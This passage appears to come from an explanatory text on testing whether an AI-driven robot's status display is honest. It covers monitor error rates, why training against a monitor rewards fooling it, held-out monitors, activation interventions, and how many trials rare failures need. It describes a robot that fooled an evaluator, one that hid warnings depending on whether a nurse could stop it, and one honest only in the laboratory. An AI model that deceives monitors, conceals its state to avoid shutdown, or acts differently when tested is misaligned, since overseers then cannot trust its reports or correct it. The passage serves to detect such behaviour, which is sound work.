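A monitor makes mistakes, and false accusations weaken the incentive to be honest. In the tray example with $c = 2$ and a penalty of 1, false displays earn an average reward of −0.1 if the monitor catches half of them. If it also wrongly penalises 10% of honest warnings, those earn −0.1 too, so the robot no longer gets a higher reward for honesty. With a penalty of 1, the detection rate has to exceed the false accusation rate by more than 40 percentage points, though a larger penalty would allow a smaller gap.

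Training against a monitor creates a harder problem because it rewards anything that satisfies the monitor. The evaluator who watched the simulated hand was in effect a monitor, and the robot learned to pass without grasping anything. If developers keep the monitor's results out of training, they don't reward the robot for fooling it, but the monitor can then only raise an alarm and doesn't make the display more accurate.

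One compromise is to train with one monitor and keep a second for testing only. If the display passes the first and fails the second, the robot may have learned to pass the first monitor instead of showing its state. The second monitor should use different sensors, since two cameras in the same position would both have missed the gap between the hand and the object. The second monitor also becomes gradually less useful if developers keep adjusting the training until the robot passes, because they are then selecting for robots that pass that monitor.

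### Changing the state to test the display

Finally, a tester can change the robot's state and check whether the display changes to match, as in the earlier tests with carts and unplugged motors. For a learned controller, the tester can do this by changing the activations directly. The push towards "desperate" was one such test, and it revealed a change in behaviour that a reader of the text could easily have missed.

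To test specifically for concealment, a tester can loosen the robot's grip on the tray while a nurse stands by the stop button, then repeat the test with nobody around. If the warning light stays off only when the nurse is there, the display probably depends on whether somebody could stop the robot. If the light stays off both times, the cause is still unclear, because a robot that always trained near a nurse may have learned to leave it off everywhere.

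Such tests cover only the states testers think to create. A robot could also behave differently in a test that looks different from normal work, like the robot that was honest only in the laboratory.

Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a robot hides its warning in 1% of risky situations, a tester who creates 100 such situations has a 37% chance of seeing no failure ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 300 situations. A hardware interlock doesn't have this problem, but it can't cover a state that exists only in software, such as the robot's uncertainty about its grip.
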